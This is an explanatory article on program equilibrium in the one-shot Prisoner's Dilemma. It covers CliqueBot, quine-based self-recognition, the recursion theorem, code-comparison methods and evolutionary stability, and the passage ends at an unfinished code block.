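# Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code: CliqueBot and program equilibrium

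## A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and its familiar story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor offers the same bargain to two accomplices held in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a minor charge. So both confess, and both serve more time than if they had both stayed silent.

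In one variant of the game, computer programs take the prisoners' place. Two people each submit a program, each program reads the other's source code, and the programs then play a single round. Unlike the prisoners, a program can make its move depend on exactly which program it faces. The simplest program that achieves cooperation this way is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

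### The payoffs and the case for defecting

The payoffs below come from *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988), an early paper on the version played by programs. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector). Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and any game with T > R > P > S poses the same dilemma.

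If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row one more unit in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Column's position mirrors Row's, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating. Row can decide to defect knowing only its own payoffs, without knowing what Column wants or whether Column is rational.

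Howard adds two weaker arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Defecting is also the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0.

If the players know how many rounds they will play, every Nash equilibrium still leads to defection in every round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain, because a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so anything that sustains cooperation must be in place before anyone moves.

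### The program game

The players agree on a programming language, and each writes a program in it without seeing the other's. A computer then gives each program the full text of the other as input and runs them both. Each program outputs a move, C or D, and the players collect the payoffs that the table assigns to that pair of moves. In an example from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), two programmers on a shared machine decide in this way whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each would like to use the other's space but would rather keep their own closed. The setup is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files, a fact Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's work of the 1940s.

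The players now choose programs. Defecting still earns one unit more than cooperating against any fixed move by the opponent, but the opponent's move may now depend on the code the player submits. So although the move D dominates the move C, DefectBot, the program that defects whatever code it reads, does not dominate the other programs. Against CliqueBot, DefectBot earns 1, while a second CliqueBot would earn 2.

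Howard illustrates this with an imaginary tournament of five DefectBots and five CliqueBots (which Howard calls MIRROR), in which every program plays every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 1 point from each of the five DefectBots and 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots, for a total of 13. The advantage comes entirely from playing copies of itself, so a lone CliqueBot among nine DefectBots would score 9 like everyone else.

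A program may never stop running. The most natural plan for playing well is to simulate the opponent and respond to what it does, but if both programs follow this plan, each simulates the other simulating it without end, and neither ever moves. The rules must therefore specify what happens when a program doesn't stop, and different papers use different rules.

Howard limits the running time or the number of steps. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and adds that in a richer language each program would have to reach a move whatever the others contain. Tennenholtz also assumes that submitting a faulty program gives that player such a bad payoff, and everyone else such a good one, that nobody has a reason to do it. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action, used if the program runs forever or outputs anything other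 than a legal move.

The choice of rule can matter a lot. Rubinstein considers a game whose two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. A program that makes the best reply to every possible opponent exists if both players have the same default action, but not if their defaults differ. The choice doesn't affect CliqueBot, because comparing two texts takes a finite number of steps.

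### Program equilibrium and exploitability

A program equilibrium, in Tennenholtz's definition, is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one alone. For two players, write u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q) for what they earn when the first submits p and the second submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if

u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and u₂(p, q) ≥ u₂(p, q′) for every program q′.

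This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs. A game can have many such equilibria. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against a DefectBot. Two CliqueBots are also in equilibrium, because if either is replaced by a program with a different text, the other defects and the replacement earns at most 1. Both pairs satisfy the definition, although each CliqueBot earns 2 and each DefectBot earns only 1, so players who want the better equilibrium have to coordinate on it.

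Equilibrium is a property of programs taken together, but a builder who doesn't know what the opponent will submit also wants to know how a program fares against every possible opponent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program X "unexploitable" if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. In the payoffs above, an unexploitable program never gets 0, so it always gets at least 1. DefectBot offers the same guarantee, but a cautious player doesn't have to submit a program that always defects. An unexploitable program that cooperates with some opponents also guarantees at least 1, and it can get 2 when both programs cooperate.

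### Where the idea came from

Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966, before the version with programs, that rational players might cooperate in a single round, and Howard restates his argument. If both players are completely rational, and know this of each other, then they are very similar individuals in the same situation. They will therefore decide alike, just as two good students who work the same sum get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both players. Rapoport did not press the argument and later supported a different resolution.

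Hofstadter named the argument in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Reasoners are "superrational" if they take into account that they belong to a group of reasoners who all do the same. Such players see that they will all reach the same choice, so they ask only which choice is better if everyone makes it, and they cooperate.

Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each sent in a single move to be played against all nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector won $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than the argument. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. The trial was small and informal, and Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed the players' rationality more. Still, the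 result gives little reason to expect clever people to find the argument compelling unprompted.

The usual objection is that even if the players are similar, one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other has chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both positions still have committed defenders. Exchanging source code avoids much of this dispute, because a player's program can check whether the opponent is similar instead of assuming it, and the opponent's move does depend on what the player submitted.

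That exchange appears in Ken Binmore's 1987 paper *Modeling Rational Players*. Binmore treats players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and supposes that they swap Gödel numbers before play. A machine's Gödel number is an integer that encodes its complete description. Howard credits Binmore with the image of players walking around with these numbers on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues point out that cooperation was still irrational in Binmore's analysis.

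Preston McAfee had already reached the opposite result. In an unpublished 1984 paper, written at the University of Western Ontario, he showed that a program can recognize its own code and applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard found the same program independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print.

In 1998 Rubinstein compared the idea with two similar-sounding rules. The first is to cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates. This is not yet an algorithm, because two players who follow it could both cooperate or both defect, and the rule doesn't determine which. The second is to cooperate because the opponent will otherwise defect. To follow it, each player must know the opponent's intentions, but those depend on the player's own action. Cooperating if and only if the opponent is like oneself avoids both difficulties, because whether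 two texts match is settled before either player moves.

Tennenholtz, writing with software agents on the internet in mind, introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 and extended the analysis well beyond this one game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, divide the credit by saying that Howard introduced the concept and Tennenholtz formalized it further, which leaves out McAfee. The name CliqueBot is the youngest part of the story. Barasz and colleagues chose it because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. In pseudocode:

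```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code: return C
    else: return D
```

The computer supplies only `opponent_code`, so CliqueBot has to produce `my_code` itself. It can do this if it is a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

### Five checks for a program

It would be convenient to look for the program that does best against every opponent, but there isn't one. Barasz and colleagues give a short proof. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, and against that opponent X does worse than almost anything else would. A builder has to settle for a list of properties worth having. These five cover most of what the literature asks for:

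1. The program always halts, whatever code it reads, including its own. Without this it may have no move to make.
2. It cooperates with its copy. Two players who submit the same program then get 2 each. DefectBot fails here.
3. It is unexploitable. CooperateBot, the program that cooperates whatever it reads, fails this check as badly as a program can.
4. It cooperates with suitable programs written differently. "Suitable" means, roughly, that the other program would cooperate in return and that its cooperation depends on getting the same treatment.
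5. It does not cooperate needlessly with CooperateBot. Defecting against CooperateBot earns 3 where cooperating earns 2, and CooperateBot will not respond.

Program equilibrium is missing from the list because it follows from two of the items. If a program cooperates with its copy and is unexploitable, a rival can get cooperation out of it only by cooperating too, so no rival earns more than the 2 that a copy earns. The three simplest programs compare like this:

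| Check | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts | yes | yes | yes |
| Cooperates with its copy | yes | no | yes |
| Unexploitable | no | yes | yes |
| Cooperates with suitable programs written differently | yes | no | no |
| Defects against CooperateBot | no | yes | yes |

CliqueBot's only failure, that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is serious. Howard already saw that adding a few spaces to one line produces a new type of program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. He called cooperating more widely without becoming exploitable "a genuine problem", and much of the later work tries to solve it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer see program games as a model for AI agents and for institutions that are transparent to each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, they call the equilibria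 that Tennenholtz constructed "very brittle" and look for sturdier ones.

The disputed check is the one about CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw for a program to pass up the extra unit, while others consider it a merit not to exploit an opponent that always cooperates. The philosophers who designed conditional strategies for this game also disagreed about it. David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, while Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" defects and gets the 3.

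## Writing a program that recognizes its own code

CliqueBot compares the opponent's code with `my_code`, but a programmer can't supply `my_code` by pasting the program's whole text into the program as a quoted string. The program would then contain both the string and the instructions around it. If the string has n characters and the instructions have m, the program has at least n + m characters, so the string is too short to be the whole text. Pasting in the longer text makes the program longer again.

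The way out is to store part of the text and compute the rest, which is how a quine works. Douglas Hofstadter took the name from the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. The University of Waterloo course notes *4. Recursion Theorem* give a two-line example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program with a gap in it, marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` turns into a single percent sign. The template is shorter than the program, but the program uses it twice, once as the text with the gap and once as the quoted text that fills the gap. A program that recognizes itself builds its own code in the same way, then compares it with the opponent's code instead of printing it.

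### Howard's algorithm in English and in BASIC

Howard first presents the idea as an algorithm in English, which inspects a proposed algorithm and declares whether it is the same as itself. The text consists of some instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. If A stands for the instructions, the whole text is A"A". In paraphrase, A goes like this:

1. Check that the proposed algorithm begins with the text in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
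2. Check that the rest of it is that same text again, in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, declare that it is the same algorithm. Otherwise declare that it is a different one.
4. The text in question is as follows.

The text in quotation marks is A, so step 1 checks for A, step 2 checks for "A", and only A"A" passes both. The quoted text doesn't need to contain another copy of itself, because the program checks for it twice.

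Howard's appendix turns this into a BASIC program of 37 lines, numbered in tens:

| Lines | Contents |
|---|---|
| 10 to 180 | 18 lines of code |
| 190 to 360 | 18 DATA lines, each repeating one line of code |
| 370 | END |

In BASIC, a DATA line holds values that the program can fetch one at a time, and the command RESTORE goes back to the first of them. Line 50 of Howard's program is `50 RESTORE`, and the matching data line is `230 DATA RESTORE`.

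The program reads the opponent's listing line by line while it makes two passes through its own data. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each stored line to get the code line the opponent should have at that point, such as `50 RESTORE`. On the second pass, it puts a line number and the word DATA in front of the same stored lines to get the lines of the data section, such as `230 DATA RESTORE`. Finally, it checks for `370 END`. At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program". To make it play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a programmer would replace "Different Program" with D and "Same Program" with C, both in the code and in the DATA lines that repeat it.

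Anyone who edits the program has to make each change twice, once in the code and once in the DATA lines. If someone adds a space to a code line but not to its DATA line, the new program still checks for the old text and fails to recognize its own copies.

Howard mentions an earlier attempt at recognition in Robert Axelrod's tournaments, where programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. A program by J. Graaskamp tried to identify its twin from the other program's first 56 moves. That method needs many rounds, whereas a program that compares code can recognize its twin before the first move.

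### A shorter version, traced on two inputs

In a modern language the same program takes four lines. The line numbers are not part of it:

```
1  data = "..."
2  my_code = "data = " + quote(data) + newline + data
3  if opponent_code == my_code: return C
4  else: return D
```

The dots stand for the full text of lines 2 to 4. The function `quote` puts a text in quotation marks, using exactly the notation of line 1.

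Suppose the opponent is an exact copy.

- Line 1 stores the text of lines 2 to 4 under the name `data`.
- Line 2 writes `data = ` and then the stored text in quotation marks, which reproduces line 1. It then starts a new line and adds the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces lines 2 to 4. Now `my_code` holds the whole program.
- Line 3 compares the two texts, finds no difference and returns C.

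The copy goes through the same steps, so both players get 2.

Now suppose the opponent's author has changed one character, the C at the end of line 3, to D. The altered program defects against everyone. The original builds the same `my_code` as before, since lines 1 and 2 don't depend on the opponent. The comparison finds a difference at the end of line 3, where the opponent's code has D and `my_code` has C. So the original goes on to line 4 and returns D, and both players get 1. If the comparison had skipped that character, the original would have cooperated and gotten 0, while the altered copy got 3.

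The altered copy doesn't rebuild its own text. Its author changed line 3 but not the stored text in line 1, so line 2 still produces the original program. Line 2 rebuilds whatever text the stored data describe, which can be another program's. Howard points out that someone could therefore write two programs, P and Q, that recognize each other but not themselves. One way is to begin P with the line `side = 1` and Q with `side = 2`, keep everything else the same, and have each program rebuild the shared text with the other number at the top.

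### The recursion theorem and the existence proof

Lines 1 and 2 would still work if the rest of the program did something else with `my_code`, such as printing it or counting its letters. The builder would only have to store the new instructions in line 1. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this. For any computation that takes the text of a program and some further input, there is a program that carries out the computation on its own text and whatever input it receives. So a programmer can refer to "my own code" when writing an algorithm, and some program will do what the algorithm describes.

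Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the theorem to prove that a self-recognizing program exists without having to write one. Every program gets a number, its index, from which an algorithm can recover the full text. Write φₑ(y) for the output of the program with index e when its input is y. The theorem then says that for every computable function f of two numbers there is an index e such that

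φₑ(y) = f(e, y) for every y.

If the computation of f(e, y) never ends, then program e never stops on input y either.

The proof takes four steps, with y as the index of the opponent's program:

1. Define a function h by h(x, y) = C if x = y, and h(x, y) = D otherwise.
2. This function is computable, because an algorithm can compare two numbers in a finite number of steps.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an index e such that φₑ(y) = h(e, y) for every y.
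4. Program e therefore outputs C if the opponent's index is e, and D if it is anything else.

Program e is a CliqueBot. It also halts against every opponent, because h has a value for every pair of numbers. Nakayama requires this of any program meant to recognize its opponents.

Nakayama proves the result for any relation between x and y that an algorithm can always decide, and equality is the simplest case. The proof would fail at step 2 if h instead returned C whenever x and y behave alike, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

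The proof doesn't depend on a particular programming language, such as BASIC or Python, so neither does the existence of CliqueBot. Because h always has a value, the theorem gives infinitely many suitable indices, so there are infinitely many CliqueBots.

### When the computer supplies the program's own source

A programmer needs none of this if the computer gives each program its own text along with the opponent's. In Tennenholtz's language, MYPROGRAM refers to the text of the program that contains it, and P1 and P2 refer to the programs of players 1 and 2. The program for the Prisoner's Dilemma just tests whether P1 = P2, so it doesn't need MYPROGRAM. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a language with built-in terms for a program itself, `.self`, and its opponent, `.opp`. The language also has a test,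 `.eq`, for whether two programs are literally the same, so `.eq .opp .self` expresses CliqueBot's condition.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also lets programs see their own source, but notes that all the paper's results would hold without this rule because the programs could be quines. The rule does make programs shorter. Nearly half of Howard's program, 18 of its 37 lines, is stored data. Program length can matter when there is a character limit, as in the tournament of JavaScript programs that the host Daniel Filan describes in AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld.

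The two methods also differ when an opponent simulates the program. A program that takes its own source as an input must get it from the opponent, which could supply a false one, whereas a quine generates its own source. For CliqueBot, this affects only the simulation's result, because in the actual game the computer supplies the correct source.

Reading the program's own file from disk is less reliable than either method. The organizer may forbid access to files, or may add code to each file before running it, in which case the program would read a text that differs from the one its opponents received.

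### Bytes, tokens or syntax trees

So far "identical" has meant identical character by character, or byte by byte in a computer's memory. A builder could instead compare tokens, the words and symbols into which a compiler splits the code, or abstract syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. The table shows how each method classifies a copy with a small change, assuming that the computer supplies each program's own source:

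| Change to the copy | Bytes | Tokens | Syntax trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra space between two symbols | different | same | same |
| Unnecessary parentheses | different | different | same |
| A variable renamed throughout | different | different | different |
| The test reversed and the two outcomes swapped | different | different | different |

In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives an extra space and a reversed test as examples of differences that make exact matching fail. In the reversed test, one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs don't match, although both programmers had the same idea.

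A builder can deal with renamed variables by giving both programs standard names before comparing them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, transformed code in this way to test whether large language models could tell from a strategy's code alone if it would cooperate. Because comments and names might reveal the answer, they removed all comments and used the syntax tree to replace the names of classes (named units of code) with uninformative ones. In a further version, they replaced every name in the code. These changes did not alter the program's logic, so a comparison could also ignore comments and names.

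Every difference that the comparison ignores must be one that cannot change a move. Removing all the spaces before comparing sounds harmless, but in Python the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines belong to an `if`:

```
move = "C"
if opponent_code != my_code:
    checked = True
    move = "D"
```

Suppose the last line of a Python CliqueBot is indented under an `if` statement, so that the program defects only against programs that differ from it. If someone moves that line to the left margin, the program defects against everyone. The two versions are identical once spaces are removed, so a CliqueBot that ignored spaces would cooperate with the altered version and get 0. Comparing tokens avoids this mistake because Python's tokenizer records changes of indentation as tokens. Ignoring variable names can cause a similar mistake. If a program stores its moves in variables, and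 the comparison replaces all variable names with the same word, then returning `cooperate` and returning `defect` look the same. The comparison should instead give each name its own replacement and use it consistently.

Quines make comparing tokens or trees harder, because a parser preserves every character inside a quoted string. Suppose a second author adds a space to a quine's code and to its stored text, so that the two still match. The parser drops the space in the code but keeps the one in the string, so the new tree differs from the original's. Comparing trees is easier when the computer supplies the source, because the program then doesn't need stored text. In the language that Duclaux and colleagues define, programs are trees from the start, so there are no spaces or comments to ignore.

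Comparing bytes is the safest choice for a builder who can't influence the rules and has no agreement with the other player. The program may reject a harmless variant of its own code and lose the chance to get 2 instead of 1, but it will never accept a defector's code as a match.

### Stored data

A program's behavior can also depend on data it stores outside its instructions. Howard counts this data as part of the program. In Howard's imaginary tournament, a program may record how earlier opponents played. Two CliqueBots that start out identical but record different games no longer match, so they defect against each other.

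Two programs with the same code can make different moves if they read different data. A program might look up its move in a settings file, and two players could submit the same code with C in one file and D in the other. If the comparison covered only the code, the player with C would get 0. So either the comparison has to include every file that the program reads, or the rules have to forbid such files. A CliqueBot that keeps no records and reads only the two source codes avoids the problem.

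### Running time and halting

Comparing bytes takes very little time, even when the opponent's program is huge. If CliqueBot's own text has n characters, it reads at most n + 1 characters of the opponent's, because by then it has found either a difference or extra text. Howard's BASIC program has the same property, since its own data determine when each pass ends. A shorter opponent fails to match because its END line comes too early, and a longer one fails because it has something other than `370 END` at that point.

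Comparing syntax trees takes more care because the program must first parse its opponent's code, which may contain errors or so many nested parentheses that the parser crashes or runs out of time. In the JavaScript tournament that Filan describes, a program that ran for too long was disqualified. A programmer can limit the length of code the program will parse and have it treat any code that fails to parse as different from its own, so that it returns D instead of crashing.

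With any of these methods, CliqueBot reads the opponent's code but never runs it, so it can't get stuck in the endless simulation that can occur when programs run each other. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every program halts with a move against every other. CliqueBot always halts with a move, even against an opponent that never halts.

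## Checking that nobody gains by submitting a different program

Suppose both players submit the same CliqueBot, whose text is K. Each copy finds that the other's text matches its own and returns C, so each player gets R. Now suppose the second player replaces K with a different program q, while the first player keeps K.

1. The text of q differs from K, so the comparison fails and K returns D.
2. If q returns C, the second player gets S. If q returns D, the second player gets P.
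3. P is greater than S, so the second player gets at most P, which is less than R.

The second player loses at least R − P, or one unit with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, by changing programs. The same holds for the first player, so two copies of K are a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues fit the argument into a footnote, because it doesn't depend on how q works. The program q may simulate K, prove theorems about it or flip a coin. A coin flip gives the second player an average of S and P, which is less than P.

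The equilibrium is also strict, meaning that a player who switches to any other program does worse. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two moves are an equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium. But the DefectBot equilibrium isn't strict, because a player who replaces DefectBot with K still gets 1. The other player can then get 2 by also submitting K. So the players can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation one at a time, without either losing anything, if the second player knows which text to copy. If they later return to DefectBot, the first player to switch loses a unit.

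Two CliqueBots with different texts defect against each other. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 2 instead of 1 by submitting the other's text. Both players submitting the same CliqueBot text is a cooperative equilibrium whichever text they use, so the proof doesn't determine which one they should choose.

### Why defecting no longer dominates

The dominance argument compares Row's options while holding Column's choice fixed. In the program game that choice is a program, and holding a program fixed doesn't fix its move. If Column has submitted K, Row's options include these:

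| Row's program | Row's move | K's move | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | C | C | 2 |
| CooperateBot | C | D | 0 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 |
| K, altered to return D after a match | D | D | 1 |

No program Row submits can earn 3 against K. To earn 3, Row's program would have to return D while K returns C, but K returns C only to a program that also returns C.

A player cannot gain by changing K to return D after it finds a match. The opponent is certain to cooperate at that point, so returning D would earn 3, but the changed program would have a different text, and K would not have matched it.

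The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about people who can see each other's intentions. Why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention if the player would gain by ignoring it? That worry doesn't arise here because the computer runs whatever text the player submitted. If players could change their program's output after exchanging code, the proof would fail.

### Cooperating with a copy and cooperating with a twin

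The result resembles Rapoport's and Hofstadter's argument that similar players should cooperate because they will decide alike. Philosophers discuss an extreme case in which a player faces an exact twin who will make the same choice, although neither can influence the other. Newcomb's problem is similar. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more, yet the people who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million.

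Suppose the twin makes the same move as the player with probability r. If the player treats the choice as evidence about the twin, the expected payoff is 2r for cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r for defecting. Cooperating is better when r is above 3/4. If the player counts only what the choice causes, r is irrelevant and defecting is always better.

The people who submit programs don't have to decide which of these calculations is right, because they are in what *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) calls "an ordinary strategic situation". The equilibrium proof holds the other player's program fixed, as the causal calculation requires, and K is still the best reply to K. A player doesn't need to be confident of a match. If the other player submits K with probability p and DefectBot otherwise, then K earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, while DefectBot earns 1, so K does better whenever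 p is above zero.

Two players with the same program still have separate interests, because each CliqueBot's owner collects only that program's payoff. Howard considers the objection that such players are really one individual, so that no game takes place. If they did share a single interest, each would care about the sum of the two payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

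The equilibrium proof also works for two different programs, such as Howard's P and Q, which recognize each other but not themselves. If Q's owner submits anything else, P defects and the replacement earns at most 1. Howard compares such pairs to symbiosis.

### CliqueBots among DefectBots

In Howard's imaginary tournament of five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, the DefectBots scored 9 and the CliqueBots 13. More generally, let a tournament have N programs, of which k are copies of one CliqueBot and the others are DefectBots. Each program plays every other once, so the totals are

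CliqueBot: (k − 1)R + (N − k)P

DefectBot: (N − 1)P

When there are k CliqueBots, each scores (k − 1)(R − P) more points than a DefectBot, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The difference is 4 points in Howard's example. Even with only two CliqueBots among eight DefectBots, each CliqueBot scores 10 points and each DefectBot scores 9.

In a large population with random pairings, let x be the share of CliqueBots. A CliqueBot meets a copy with probability x, so it averages xR + (1 − x)P, while a DefectBot averages P. The CliqueBot's advantage is x(R − P), which is positive whenever there are any CliqueBots.

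CliqueBots have only a small advantage while they are rare. In one version of replicator dynamics, each program's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its average payoff, so programs that earn more than the average become more common. CliqueBots that start at 1% of the population grow to only about 1.01% in one generation, while those that start at 50% grow to 60%.

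If two versions of CliqueBot with different texts make up shares x and y of a population, and the rest always defects, they earn average payoffs of 1 + x and 1 + y. The version that starts out more common therefore earns more and takes over, even if the other's code is neater or faster.

### Evolutionary stability

Nakayama compares the three simplest programs using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what the program on the left earns:

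| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 |

CliqueBot ties with DefectBot in the first two columns and does better in the last. If these were the only programs, CliqueBot would weakly dominate DefectBot.

Two DefectBots and two CliqueBots are both equilibria here, but only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable. A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions:

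1. No strategy earns more against x than x itself does.
2. If some other strategy y earns just as much against x, then x earns more against y than y does against itself.

DefectBot meets the first condition, since nothing earns more than 1 against it. But CliqueBot also earns 1 against it, so the second condition applies. DefectBot fails that condition because it earns 1 against CliqueBot, while CliqueBot earns 3 against itself. CliqueBot passes the test. It earns 3 against itself, and DefectBot and CooperateBot earn less against it, so the second condition doesn't apply. Any strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with a copy of itself passes for the same reason. CooperateBot fails the first condition, because DefectBot earns 4 against it.

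CliqueBot is a better solution to the one-shot game than Tit for Tat is to the repeated one, although Howard describes them as solutions in the same sense. (Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy for the repeated game passes this test if every strategy can appear as a mutant, because each has "neutral mutants" that play exactly as it does when they meet it or each other.

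Players who always cooperate do as well as Tit for Tat in a population of Tit for Tat players, so selection doesn't remove them. If they become common, defectors can exploit them. The same can happen in a population of FairBots, programs that cooperate with any opponent they can prove will cooperate. No variant of CliqueBot does as well as the original in a population of CliqueBots, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference is harmless.

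The test covers one kind of mutant at a time, but CliqueBots can also withstand a mixed group. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and invaders of any kind make up a share e of the population. An invader gets at most 1 against a CliqueBot and at most 3 against another invader, so it averages at most (1 − e) + 3e = 1 + 2e. A CliqueBot gets 2 against a copy and at least 1 against an invader, so it averages at least 2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e. CliqueBots therefore earn more than every kind of invader if invaders make up less than a third of the population.

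### Labels that a mutant can fake

A similar idea in biology is the green-beard gene, which gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and makes them recognize and help others who have it. W. D. Hamilton described the possibility in 1964. The gene is vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but don't help. Wu and Han (2026) call these mutants "falsebeards" in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*. Howard calls CliqueBot the extreme case in which the label is the gene itself. A mutant of CliqueBot can't keep the label and stop cooperating, because changing its behavior changes its text.

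Howard doubted that green beards existed in nature, but biologists have since proposed several. In the red imported fire ant, for instance, workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it.

*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) describes the creation of a falsebeard, a cell with the label but not the altruism, in the laboratory. *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba whose cells gather when they starve. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk, and the rest become spores. One gene produces the label, and a neighboring gene produces the receptor that detects it. The researchers deleted the receptor gene and left the label intact. Mixed with normal cells, the mutants produced more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells produced 24% fewer. Mutants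 whose label didn't match their partners' failed to cheat, so the label protected normal cells from cells with a different label but not from falsebeards with the same one.

Faking is harder in the yeast that Wu and Han studied. Its cells use a surface protein, which takes resources to make, to stick together in clumps that protect them from acid. A cell both contributes to a clump and joins it by making the protein. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of cells with and without the gene for the protein, those with it made up more than 80% of the clumped cells after 36 hours. Some cells without the gene still got in, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In a separate test under acid stress, cells without the gene reduced the growth of those that had it.

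Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) describes a version of the problem that doesn't require genes, called the "secret handshake". In a population of defectors, a mutant sends a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff, cooperates with anyone who sends the same signal, and defects against everyone else. It gets 1 against the defectors and 2 against its own kind, so it spreads just as CliqueBot would. A second mutant then sends the signal but always defects. It gets 3 against the cooperating signalers, who get only 2 against each other, so it replaces them. Robson concludes that the handshake can bring about cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma temporarily but not permanently.

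The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work by Santos and colleagues, which shows that a second signal can restart cooperation, so the population may cycle between cooperation and defection. Cooperation predominates in finite populations if there are many signals and mutation is slow enough.

The equivalent of the second mutant here would be a copy of CliqueBot altered to return D after a match, and it would get only 1 against CliqueBot. This protection depends on the computer passing on the code it will actually run. Nakayama limits the analysis to "honest players", and Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial feature of the setup. If a player could show K to the opponent but run DefectBot, the displayed text would be a signal that can be faked, like the green beard, and the impostor would get 3.

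### No program is best against every opponent

The equilibrium proof shows that K is the best reply to K, not that it is the best reply to everything. Barasz and colleagues' proof that no program is best against everyone relies on an opponent that defects only against a given program X. In code, it makes the same kind of comparison as CliqueBot:

```
Y(opponent_code):
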